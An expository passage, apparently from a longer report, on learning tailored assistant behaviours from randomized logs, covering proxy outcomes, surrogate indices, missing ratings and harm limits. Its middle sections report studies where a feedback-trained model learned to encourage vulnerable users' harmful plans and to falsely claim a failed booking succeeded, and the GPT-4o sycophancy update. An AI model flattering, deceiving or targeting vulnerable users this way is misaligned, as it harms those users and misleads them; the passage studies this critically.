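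An assistant's operator can estimate in advance how many thumbs-up a randomized test will lose. If the weights are self-normalized, measuring a 50% success rate with a standard error of one percentage point requires about 2,500 users who receive the rarer behaviour. If that behaviour's success rate is 20 points lower than the usual one's, the operator loses about 500 thumbs-up. The loss is the same whether the operator randomizes all traffic evenly and finishes after 5,000 conversations, or randomizes 5% of it and finishes after 100,000. The main benefit of the slower test is that the operator has more time to notice serious harm and stop.

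Designers can exclude moments from randomisation when one option would be pointless or harmful. In the trial planned in *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, people who have already logged a meal get no reminder, to avoid tiring them with messages. Everyone else gets one of three kinds of reminder with equal probability. The trial won't provide evidence about reminding people who have already logged the meal, but nobody needs a rule for choosing their reminders.

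The random draw should come from ordinary code. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, at first let a language model pick the case study for each student's oral exam. They later moved the draw into code, and list "Never delegate randomization to an LLM" among their lessons. A language model that makes the choice may also explore very little. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study that randomized participants each day among five systems for writing motivational messages. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) compares systems of the same kinds. Language models that chose the persuasion technique themselves picked the same one, stressing what the reader would gain, 60–70% of the time. The choices were more even when a bandit algorithm, which keeps trying all the options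 while it learns, chose among four techniques and a language model wrote the message. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly. They averaged 3.79 for this combination, and 3.79 and 3.89 for the two systems in which a language model chose the technique.

An operator can also randomize less as evidence accumulates. *Non-asymptotic Properties of Individualized Treatment Rules from Sequentially Rule-Adaptive Trials* (Gao, Liu and Zeng, 2022) uses OWL in a trial that does this. After a small pilot with even odds, each new patient usually gets the treatment that the current rule recommends, and gets the other with a small probability that shrinks as the trial goes on. The design guarantees overlap as long as that probability stays above zero. Gao and colleagues prove that following the current rule more often improves outcomes for the trial's own patients but slows learning of the final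 rule. In their simulations, patients in the trial did considerably better than under existing designs, and the final rule was only slightly worse. An assistant's users and questions keep changing, so its operator has a reason to set a minimum for this probability. With a minimum of 1% instead of 5%, it takes five times as many novices to collect the same number of short answers.

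## When the recorded outcome is only a proxy for the user's good

Randomizing an assistant's behaviour removes confounding and guarantees overlap, but the recorded outcome can still be a poor measure of the user's good. Suppose an operator tosses a coin to decide whether each of 1,000 novices gets an explanation or a short answer. As before, explanations get a thumbs-up from 60% and short answers from 40%. A week later, the operator asks everyone to solve a similar problem alone. Only 30% of the novices who got an explanation succeed, compared with 50% of those who got a short answer, perhaps because the second group had to work out the missing steps themselves.

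OWL gives every novice an explanation when the thumbs-up is its outcome. The thumbs-up rate rises from 50% under the coin toss to 60%, as estimated, but the share of novices who can solve the later problem falls from 40% to 30%. With the later test as the outcome and the same weights, OWL would choose short answers, and 50% would solve the problem.

An operator could easily miss this, because users who gave a thumbs-up did better on the test:

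| Behaviour | Thumbs-up? | Users | Solved the later problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Yes | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Explanation | No | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Short answer | Yes | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Short answer | No | 300 | 90 | 30% |

Of the 500 users who gave a thumbs-up, 56% solved the problem, compared with 24% of the other 500. A thumbs-up predicts learning both in the log as a whole and within each behaviour, but users learn less from the behaviour that gets more of them.

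### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy is good enough for choosing between two behaviours if, in every subgroup the rule can distinguish, the behaviour with the higher average proxy also has the higher average real outcome. It doesn't have to show accurately how large the difference is or which subgroups do best overall.

Estimating the size of the effect requires a further condition. Medical researchers often use a surrogate, an early outcome such as tumour size that stands in for a later one such as survival. The usual condition, proposed by the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989, is that among people with the same surrogate and the same earlier characteristics, the treatment is unrelated to the later outcome. The data in the table violate this condition, because pleased users solved the problem 40% of the time after explanations and 80% after short answers.

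Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the late one:

μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

Here Y is the late outcome, S the surrogates and X the earlier characteristics. The analyst fits this function to past records that contain the late outcome, then computes it for everyone in a new experiment that records the surrogates but not the late outcome. The difference between the treatments in the function's average value equals the effect on the late outcome under three assumptions. The experiment must be free of confounding, Prentice's condition must hold, and the surrogates must predict the late outcome in the same way in the past records and the experiment (Athey and colleagues call this comparability).

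If thumbs-up is the only surrogate in the novices' example, the index is 56% for pleased users and 24% for the rest. Its average is 0.6 × 56% + 0.4 × 24% = 43.2% for explanations and 36.8% for short answers. It therefore predicts that explanations raise the success rate by 6.4 points, when they lower it by 20. Athey and colleagues give a formula for the error when Prentice's condition fails:

true effect − index effect = E[ ( μ(S, 1) − μ(S, 0) ) × ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S)) / ( ρ(1 − ρ) ) ]

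μ(s, 1) and μ(s, 0) are the mean late outcomes with and without the treatment among people with surrogate value s. ρ(s) is the share of those people who got the treatment, and ρ is the share overall. (The formula in this form leaves out X.) Explanations are 40 points worse among pleased users and 15 points worse among the rest, an average of −27.5. The second factor is (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96 in both groups, so the error is −26.4 points, which is exactly the gap between +6.4 and −20.

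A better surrogate would correct the estimate. Suppose the log also shows whether users worked out the final step themselves. A quarter did after an explanation, and half did after a short answer. Later, 90% of those who did and 10% of those who didn't solve the similar problem, whichever behaviour they received and whatever they thought of it. The index is then 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30% for explanations and 50% for short answers, which are the true rates. The estimate still depends on comparability. If the index came from an older product, where working out the final step made a difference of 80 points to the later success rate, and it makes a difference of only 40 in the current product, the predicted 20-point effect would really be 10.

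Athey and colleagues tested the index on a randomized job training programme in Riverside, California, which raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They fitted the index to 13,725 people in three other places, using only the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, and it gave an estimate of 6.1 points for Riverside. The raw effect on employment in those six quarters was 11.7 points, nearly double the nine-year effect. With one quarter of records, the index gave only 1.1 points, and nobody could have known from Riverside's early data alone that six quarters were enough.

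*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) makes a related comparison for tailored rules, with revenue over 18 months as the long-term outcome. A policy learned from revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform current practice. Once a surrogate index used more than the first month, the effects estimated with it were indistinguishable from those on the realized 18-month revenue.

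### The surrogate paradox

The novices' example illustrates what statisticians call the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with a better real outcome, but makes the real outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives a medical example. A drug was approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

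A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule the paradox out. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), even knowing that the surrogate itself improves the outcome on average is not enough. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together are enough:

- Under each treatment, people with a higher surrogate tend to have a better outcome.
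- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, or at least never downwards.
- Among people with the same surrogate, those who got the treatment do better than those who did not.

Explanations meet the first two conditions but not the third. An operator can check the second condition from thumbs-up ratings alone, but needs the later test results to check the other two.

Without such data, the operator has to rely on judgement. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The first is whether the treatment might harm the real outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Explanations might do this by removing the need to practise. The second is whether the surrogate and the outcome might be correlated only because something else causes both. Keen students, for example, may both rate generously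 and learn quickly. The third is whether the treatment might improve the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate improves the outcome. An explanation might please impatient users, while only patient users learn more when they are pleased. The proxy is more trustworthy if the answer to all three questions is "probably not", but here none of the answers is reassuring.

A proxy that works on average can still hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a case in which a treatment harms some people even though it makes no one's proxy measure worse and improving that measure makes no one's outcome worse.

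The methods differ in the long-term data they require:

| Aim | Long-term data | What the operator must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Test Prentice's condition | Behaviour, surrogate and late outcome for the same users | No hidden confounding of the behaviour |
| Use a surrogate index | Surrogate and late outcome for other users, with or without a record of the behaviour | Prentice's condition and comparability, which these data cannot test |
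| Rule out the paradox for a new behaviour | Behaviour, surrogate and late outcome from an earlier study | The relation between surrogate and outcome carries over |
| Learn from the late outcome itself | Late outcome for users in the experiment | Nothing about surrogates |

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) examines the assumption in the third row. It tries to measure the risk of the paradox when an earlier study recorded the real outcome and a later one recorded only the surrogate.

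### How often short-term results mislead

Online platforms face this problem because they care about results over months but usually run experiments for days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. One of their main pieces of evidence was *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which found that conclusions from 14 days of Netflix data matched those from 63 days about 95% of the time.

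The exceptions include changes to content quality, which are most like a change in how an assistant answers. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users without some of its usual quality signals, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users at first worked harder to refine their queries, then gradually came back less often.

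These comparisons support using early engagement only to predict later engagement. A novice who never learns to solve problems alone may use the assistant every day for years, so even a perfect forecast of her use would not show whether the assistant was good for her.

Sigerson and colleagues also report that most participants distrusted surrogates learned from observational data. In such data, early activity can predict later activity without causing it, for example because people with more free time are more active both this week and next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding makes estimates of long-term effects too large, and that a change can raise engagement while lowering retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction based on proximal methods.

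Optimizing a proxy can also break its connection to the outcome it stands for. One participant described teams that find a correlation between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then send a notification every seven days. OWL can make the same mistake more efficiently, because it searches all the available rules for the one that most raises the recorded number.

### Missing ratings

So far we have assumed that every user leaves a rating or that the operator counts silence as disapproval. Most assistants probably get ratings from only some of their users. For example, Ozolcer and Bae's estimates for the health coach are based only on the replies that their students rated.

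Suppose 1,000 novices get explanations and 1,000 get short answers, again by coin toss. Of the novices who get explanations, 60% are pleased, compared with 40% of those who get short answers. Half of all pleased users leave a rating. Half of the users displeased with an explanation also leave one, but only 5% of those displeased with a short answer do, perhaps because they type a follow-up question instead.

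| Behaviour | Pleased, rated | Pleased, silent | Displeased, rated | Displeased, silent | Approval among ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 60% |
| Short answer | 200 | 200 | 30 | 570 | 87% |

Short answers now look far better in the rated conversations, so an analyst who keeps only those and uses self-normalized weights or Q-learning would choose short answers for novices. Plain OWL still chooses explanations, because silent users have a weight of zero and explanations have 300 thumbs-up against 200 for short answers. But plain OWL is right only because pleased users rate equally often after both behaviours. If 80% of the users pleased by short answers rated them, short answers would get 320 thumbs-up, and plain OWL would wrongly choose them too.

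The standard correction treats leaving a rating as a second lottery with its own propensity. Let G be 1 if the user leaves a rating and 0 otherwise, and let q be the probability of a rating given everything on record. Then

V(d) = E[ G R 1(A = d(X)) / ( q p(A|X) ) ]

Weighting each rating by the inverse of the user's probability of rating corrects for missing ratings if, among users with the same records, those who rate are as satisfied as those who don't. Suppose short answers please 60% of 500 desktop users and 20% of 500 phone users, and half of the desktop users rate but only 5% of the phone users do. The log has 150 thumbs-up among 250 desktop ratings and 5 among 25 phone ratings, an overall approval rate of 56%. Weighting gives 150/0.5 + 5/0.05 = 400 pleased users out of 1,000, which matches the true rate of 40%.

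Unlike the traits that define subgroups, the records used to predict q can include events after the reply, such as a follow-up question or an abrupt departure, because these records only help work out who stayed silent.

The correction fails in the first example because whether users leave a rating depends on whether they were pleased. Overall, 50% of users who get explanations rate them, and 23% of those who get short answers do. Dividing by these probabilities gives 300/0.5 = 600 and 200/0.23 = 870, so the estimates remain 60% and 87%. The right probabilities for short answers are 0.5 for pleased users and 0.05 for displeased ones, but the operator cannot estimate them without knowing how many of the silent users were pleased. Without further assumptions, the operator can conclude from the log only that explanations please between 30% and 80% of novices, and short answers between 20% and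 97%.

Asking some of the silent users whether they were pleased would narrow these ranges. After short answers, 770 users said nothing, and 200 of them (26%) were pleased. If the operator picked 100 of the 770 at random and all of them answered, about 26 would say they were pleased, and the estimate would be (200 + 0.26 × 770)/1,000, or 40%. In practice some would not answer, so part of the range would remain.

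### Why tailoring raises the stakes

A rule that treats everyone alike has to please most users, which gives some protection to a vulnerable minority. A tailored rule removes it. Suppose an assistant can respond to a risky plan with frank advice or with agreement:

| Users | Share | Thumbs-up for frank advice | Thumbs-up for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| Vulnerable | 2% | 30% | 90% |

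The best uniform rule gives everyone frank advice, which scores 59.4%, compared with 41% for agreement. The best tailored rule scores 60.6% by encouraging the plans of vulnerable users only. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find about two in which the tailored rule made a difference.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can learn to target the users who reward harmful behaviour, even without a fixed set of behaviours to choose from. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was repeatedly trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most simulated users rewarded good advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users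 rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while responding appropriately to the rest. The same happened when the descriptions of these users did not say they were gullible.

In another setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the first model began to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety examples did not help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original.

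The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show that training can produce a model that identifies and exploits such users if they exist, but not how common they are. An operator who uses OWL with a fixed menu of behaviours faces somewhat less risk, because the rule cannot produce a lie that is not on the menu. However, the rule can still learn to select agreement for exactly the users whom agreement harms.

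### The GPT-4o update

User approval can have too much influence on a model, as happened on a large scale at OpenAI in April 2025. On April 25 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

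OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed. It noted that memory of a user's earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

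In OpenAI's A/B tests before the launch, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the positive signals, which it later called "the wrong call". Randomly assigning users to versions does not prevent this kind of error. The tests may have measured approval correctly, but OpenAI concluded that they lacked the right signals for sycophancy. It has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

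### Several outcomes at once

The most direct remedy is to record more than approval. The operator doesn't need to test every user. If 100 novices from each group took the later test, the 20-point difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 7 points, small enough to show that explanations probably teach less. Sigerson and colleagues likewise conclude that nothing replaces long-run experiments for checking a proxy, and that even a few are very valuable.

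Once the log has two outcomes, the operator can give approval a weight of w and the later test a weight of 1 − w. For novices, explanations score 60w + 30(1 − w) and short answers score 40w + 50(1 − w), so explanations win if w is above one half. The data don't determine w, and the choice matters most in the subgroups where approval and benefit conflict. OpenAI's experience is a further warning. The company already used several signals, and adding another changed the balance among them.

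Combining several imperfect proxies can also protect against a behaviour that exploits one of them. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases clicks on an advertisement but not interest in the product. An index that also includes time spent on the seller's website will usually be less wrong, although an advertiser could learn to exploit that as well.

### Reward-certified outcome weighted learning

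If the real outcome is unavailable but the operator can limit how far the proxy exaggerates it, a recent version of OWL uses that limit. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, assume that the recorded reward R and the true reward R* both lie between 0 and 1, and that a known quantity U, the certificate, satisfies

R* ≥ R − U

for essentially every person. Their method, PROWL, replaces R with R − U, or with zero if that is negative, and learns a rule from these cautious rewards. A rule's average cautious reward can never exceed its true value.

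Suppose teachers judge that a liked explanation has a real benefit to a novice of at least 0.3, and a liked short answer at least 0.7. The certificates are then 0.7 for explanations and 0.3 for short answers. Explanations have a certified value of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and short answers 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the rule correctly switches to short answers. If the teachers can say only that anything a novice likes has a benefit of at least 0.5, the values are 0.30 for explanations and 0.20 for short answers, and the rule still chooses explanations. The guarantee is valid in both cases, but it improves the choice only if the certificates reflect the difference in how much the two behaviours inflate approval.

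The certificate must also hold for each person. If the true reward is whether a novice solves the later problem, some novices who liked their explanation will fail. Unless the logged data can be used to separate them from those who succeed, U must be 1 for every novice who liked their explanation, which leaves none of the reward.

The certificate covers only the gap between recorded and true reward. PROWL also assumes that there is no hidden confounder and that every behaviour has a probability of at least ε. Its guarantee subtracts a margin for sampling error, which includes the factor 2/ε − 1. With 2,000 users, 95% confidence and the most favourable settings, this margin is at least 8 percentage points if a coin toss assigned the behaviour (ε = 0.5) and at least 25 if ε is 0.2. Ishikawa and Tamano show that an operator can learn U from separate data, but the guarantee then also depends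 on that step working.

In simulations where the proxy was too optimistic for some treatments and patients, PROWL came closer to the best rule than ordinary methods did. But the researchers gave it the correct certificates, which a real operator would rarely have. They also applied it to a randomized trial of electronic alerts about kidney injury in hospital patients. The reward combined survival, avoiding dialysis and avoiding worse kidney injury over 14 days, and the certificate covered uncertainty about how to weight them. PROWL's rule had the highest certified value of the learned rules, 0.904, but never sending an alert scored 0.905. The certificate did not cover whether 14-day outcomes were the right ones to measure.

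### Limits on the share harmed

A rule can raise the average outcome and still make many people worse off. In *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025) look for the rule with the best average outcome that harms at most a chosen share of people, such as 5%. A treatment harms someone if they would have a good outcome without it but a bad one with it. The best rule treats a subgroup only if the subgroup's expected gain exceeds its harm rate multiplied by a risk-aversion factor, which rises as the limit becomes stricter.

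The harm rate can't be measured directly because nobody experiences both outcomes. If short answers please 40% of novices and explanations please 60%, switching everyone to explanations might displease none of those who liked short answers, or all of them. The harm rate for thumbs-up is therefore between 0 and 40%. If the two reactions are unrelated, it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If their correlation is r, it is 16% − 24% × r, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 4%. An operator can use the worst case, or ask experts for a plausible minimum correlation.

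In one set of simulations, Wu and colleagues reduced the harm rate from 0.15 to 0.05, while average reward fell only from 0.56 to 0.52. They also analysed records of 5,735 intensive care patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart. A rule based only on average survival would have given the catheter to 75% of the patients, while rules that guarded against the worst case, with a limit of 5%, would have given it to about 40%.

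Their definition measures benefit and harm on the same recorded outcome, so it is of limited use when that outcome is a bad proxy. It counts a vulnerable user as helped by the rule if they give a thumbs-up to encouragement and would not have given one to frank advice. If the outcome is the later test instead, the definition does register harm to novices. Their success rate falls from 50% to 30% when explanations replace short answers, so at least 20% of them must lose the ability to solve the problem, whatever the correlation between their outcomes under the two kinds of answer.

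Wu and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that records adverse events as a separate outcome and limits them. The earlier design suits an assistant better. The operator can keep thumbs-up as the outcome to maximize and require that the share of novices who later solve a problem alone does not fall below its current level. In the coin-toss log that level is 40%, so the operator could not give explanations to every novice, because doing so would lower the share to 30%.

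## What studies of patients, students and assistant users have found

A tailored rule is worth having if it does better than the best single behaviour for everyone when tested on people whose records were not used to fit it. Few studies report exactly this comparison. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where samples are usually small. The largest study concerns students. Of the two studies of AI assistants that come closest to making this comparison, one used seven people and the other used simulated customers.

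### How noise can look like tailoring

Suppose 1,000 users fall into ten equal groups. A random half of each group gets an explanation and the other half gets a short answer, and both behaviours please 50% of users in every group. Every rule then has a true value of 50%. But in almost every group one behaviour will look better by chance, so a rule that picks the apparent winner in each group will seem to please 54% of users on average. With a hundred groups of ten users, it will seem to please 62%. Chance also inflates the result for the best uniform rule, which gives everyone the same behaviour, but that rule involves only one choice, so it will seem to please 51.3%.

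Testing the rule on new users reveals the error, since any rule will please about 50% of them. Analysts with too few people to set some aside use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the rule to nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. The score is reliable only if they also repeat, within each round, every other choice that depends on outcomes, such as the penalty λ or the list of characteristics.

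A resampling test estimates how large a gain noise alone would produce. The analyst fits a model in which each behaviour has the same effect on everyone and uses it to generate a thousand artificial logs. The analyst then runs the whole learning procedure on each one and counts how often the apparent gain over the best uniform rule is at least as large as in the real log. With the ten groups above, the average gain in the artificial logs would be 2.7 points, so a gain of three points in the real log would be unremarkable.

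Some common comparisons make a rule look better than it is, even with plenty of data. Suppose explanations please 60% of all users and short answers please 40%, and a useless rule recommends explanations to nine users in ten, picked at random. In a log where a coin toss decided which behaviour each user got, 58% of users who got the behaviour the rule recommends are pleased, against 42% of the rest. This difference is large and easily significant, yet giving everyone explanations would please 60%. The difference arises because the rule usually recommends the better behaviour, not because it chooses the right users.

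Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2023), in *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?*, use a measure that removes this advantage, the population average prescription effect. It compares a rule with random assignment in the same proportions:

V(d) − [ q V(explanations for everyone) + (1 − q) V(short answers for everyone) ]

where q is the share of people to whom the rule gives explanations. For the useless rule this is 58% − 58% = 0.

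A rule with a positive value may still not be worth using. Suppose there are equal numbers of novices and experts. Explanations please 60% of each group, while short answers please 30% of novices and 50% of experts. A rule that gives explanations only to novices scores 55%, which is five points better than random assignment in the same proportions but five points worse than giving everyone explanations. Tailoring gains nothing here because explanations do better than short answers in both groups, even though the difference is larger for novices.

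The most convincing evidence for a tailored rule comes from a new experiment that randomly assigns people to that rule or the best uniform one. The experiment can leave out people for whom the two rules agree, because they would be treated the same way under either. Suppose the rules disagree for 20% of users, and the tailored rule pleases an extra 5% of those, for an overall gain of one percentage point. With success rates near 50%, an operator would need about 3,100 users for whom the rules disagree to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, and would have to screen about 15,700 users to find them. An experiment that included everyone would need about 78,000 users.

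### Patients: small trials and wide intervals

The paper that introduced OWL in 2012 illustrated it with a trial of treatments for chronic depression. According to Gao and colleagues, the trial randomly assigned 681 outpatients to the drug nefazodone, a form of psychotherapy, or both. The combination led to significantly lower depression scores than either treatment alone, so a tailored rule has to do better than giving everyone the combination.

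However, the psychotherapy requires two clinic visits a week, and Gao and colleagues want to know whether every patient needs it. A rule that spared some patients the visits would be useful even if it only matched the combination's results. An assistant's operator might also accept equal results if short answers cost less to produce. A non-significant difference in a small sample doesn't show that results are equal, so the analyst has to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable and then show that the true loss is smaller.

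Analysts are also largely free to choose which characteristics a rule can use. Gao and colleagues picked three from this trial, while *Variable selection for estimating optimal treatment regimes with multiple treatments* started with 50, using data from the 577 patients who completed the 12-week follow-up.

**Cystic fibrosis.** Zhou and colleagues tested residual weighted learning on data from 283 children in a cystic fibrosis trial, all of whom had recently caught a bacterium that infects the lungs. The trial randomly assigned them to antibiotics every quarter ("cycled" treatment) or only after a positive culture, and followed them for 18 months. The table shows cross-validated results for two outcomes: the share of later cultures that were negative and the yearly number of lung flare-ups that needed treatment.

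| Rule | Negative cultures (higher is better) | Flare-ups per year (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cycled treatment for everyone | 89.4% | 0.725 |
| Culture-based treatment for everyone | 86.4% | 0.823 |
| OWL with a kernel | 89.4% | 0.714 |
| Residual weighting with a kernel | 90.0% | 0.667 |
| The same, with variable selection | 90.7% | 0.688 |
| Regression with variable selection | 91.3% | 0.707 |

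For the first outcome, OWL recommended cycled treatment for all 283 children, so its rule did not tailor treatment. The other learned rules did better than the best uniform rule by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. For flare-ups, residual weighting with a kernel improved the yearly rate by 0.058, or 8%.

These are among the better results in medicine, but they are probably optimistic. Zhou and colleagues chose the tuning parameters using data from all the children before running the cross-validation that produced the table. Their significance tests compare children whose treatment matched the rule with children whose treatment did not, so a low p-value may partly reflect the average advantage of cycled treatment. They give no confidence interval for the rule's gain over giving every child cycled treatment.

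The two outcomes also led to different treatment rules. The rule for negative cultures, with variable selection, assigned 168 children to cycled treatment and depended only on whether the child had a positive culture at the start. The linear rule for flare-ups assigned 105 and also relied heavily on sex and genotype, so the rules differ for at least 63 of the 283 children. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend checking several outcomes.

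*Optimizing Allocation to Telehealth and In-Person Prolonged Exposure for Women Veterans* (Argyriou, Gros and colleagues, 2024) used OWL to choose between two ways of delivering the same psychotherapy. An earlier trial had randomly assigned 122 women veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder to sessions in person or by telehealth from home, and found no average difference between the two. The outcome was a symptom score from 0 to 80, measured six months after treatment.

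The estimated mean score under the learned rule was 17.8. This was 14.6 points lower than with telehealth for everyone (95% interval 1.9 to 27.2) and 11.9 points lower than with in-person sessions for everyone (from 25.8 points lower to 2.1 points higher). The comparison with in-person sessions matters more because that was the better of the two uniform rules, and the interval for this comparison includes zero.

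Argyriou and colleagues scored the rule on each woman in turn after fitting it to the others. They also used these scores to choose the penalty, which makes the estimate somewhat optimistic. About 35% of the outcomes were missing, which left 79 women, and only some of them had received the treatment the rule recommends.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The values of a rule and its exact opposite have the same sum as the values of the two uniform rules, so the estimates imply a mean score of about 44 under the opposite assignments. That is 26 points worse than under the rule, while the standard deviation of the scores was only 22. Age, race and income have the largest coefficients in the rule, and it would be surprising if they made so much difference to whether a woman should have the same therapy in a clinic or at home.

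The rule also contradicts most of the reasoning behind it. Argyriou and colleagues expected telehealth to help rural and disabled patients, but the coefficients for these characteristics are close to zero. They expected in-person sessions to suit Black patients and those on low incomes, but the rule favours in-person sessions for white patients and telehealth for patients on low incomes. Only the coefficient for age, which favours in-person sessions for older women, matches their expectations. The unexpected results may reflect real effects, but noise would produce the same pattern.

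**Inflammatory bowel disease.** Zhao, Laber and colleagues applied EARL, their doubly robust version of OWL, to a registry of 274 patients in Rhode Island. Doctors had treated 32 aggressively from the start and the other 242 more gently at first. The estimated disease score after two years was 1.75 under the learned rule, against an observed average of 2.24 (lower is better).

This comparison with actual care cannot show that tailoring helped. Actual care was mostly gentle, while the learned rule would have treated 161 patients aggressively. If aggressive treatment is better on average, giving it to everyone would also have lowered the score. OWL's rule recommended aggressive treatment for 225 patients and had the same estimated score, 1.75. The two rules would treat at least 64 patients differently, and the data give no reason to prefer either rule.

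All the evidence about aggressive treatment comes from 32 people. Doctors tended to choose it for patients with Crohn's disease who were taking antibiotics and antidiarrhoeal drugs, while EARL tended to recommend it for patients with other forms of the disease who were not taking these drugs. Few patients in the second group had received aggressive treatment, so the estimate probably depends on a few people with large weights.

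Zhao, Laber and colleagues also tested each characteristic in the rule with a permutation test, which refits the rule many times on shuffled data. Of 11 characteristics, only body mass index was significant at the 5% level. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant 43% of the time.

To see how much the choice of method matters, Bouvier and colleagues applied 22 methods, including OWL, to data from two randomized trials, the International Stroke Trial and CRASH-3, a head injury trial. The resulting rules often disagreed about which patients to treat, although closely related methods agreed more. All of them performed poorly in validation samples. Bouvier and colleagues attribute the poor performance of the most flexible methods to overfitting.

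The poor results in validation samples suggest that patients differed little in which treatment worked better for them, or that the methods could not detect the differences. Disagreement between the rules would not be alarming by itself, because if two treatments work equally well for most patients, rules can differ about those patients without harming them. A doctor who tells a patient that an algorithm picked her treatment should also tell her that another respectable algorithm might have picked the other one.

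The Parkinson's study described earlier had the same difficulty. Every interval for the gain over the care patients actually received included zero. None of these papers reports a trial that used the learned rule to assign treatment to new patients and compared them with patients on the best single treatment.

### Students: a million people and little to personalize

*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study from CK-12, a non-profit that runs free online science courses. When a student gets a practice question wrong, the system offers one form of help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words, and lets the student try again. For several months the system chose the help uniformly at random, which gave the researchers 23.8 million records with known propensities from about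 a million students.

The researchers first looked for the best form of help for each question, which every student who got that question wrong would receive. They then tested these choices in a live experiment with more than 166,000 practice sessions, half of which continued to use random help. In biology, the share of second attempts that were correct rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions in which students reached their practice target rose from 67.6% to 71.2%.

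The first gain was close to the estimate from the log. Cross-validation on the biology records estimated a rise from 55.1% to 66.4%, or 11.3 points, and the rise in the live test was 9.8 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first averages over requests for help and the second over sessions. Still, this is good evidence that a randomized log can be used to identify better behaviours in advance.

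The learned policy adapts to the question but not to the student. Adapting to the question helped. Lesson paragraphs were the best form of help overall, but always showing one would have led to 61.5% correct second attempts in biology, compared with 67.3% for the learned policy on the same questions. For some questions, the best choice was no help. Even relevant help could do harm. On one question about membrane proteins, 25.5% of students who saw a hint defining the word "integral" answered correctly, compared with 31.3% of those who saw nothing.

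Schmucker and colleagues then asked whether different students should get different help with the same question. They used data from 420,000 students on 1,753 questions with about 7,500 forms of help, and recorded 20 characteristics, including estimated ability, response time and past use of help. For each question, they compared the form of help that was best overall with each alternative. They used a causal forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict which students would do better with the alternative. Each tree uses some students to define groups and others to estimate the effect within each group.

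Tailoring significantly improved second attempts for three of the 7,500 forms of help, and improved estimated ability at the end of the session for one. It did not significantly improve the share of students who reached the practice target, or the combined measure that the system uses as its reward, for any form of help.

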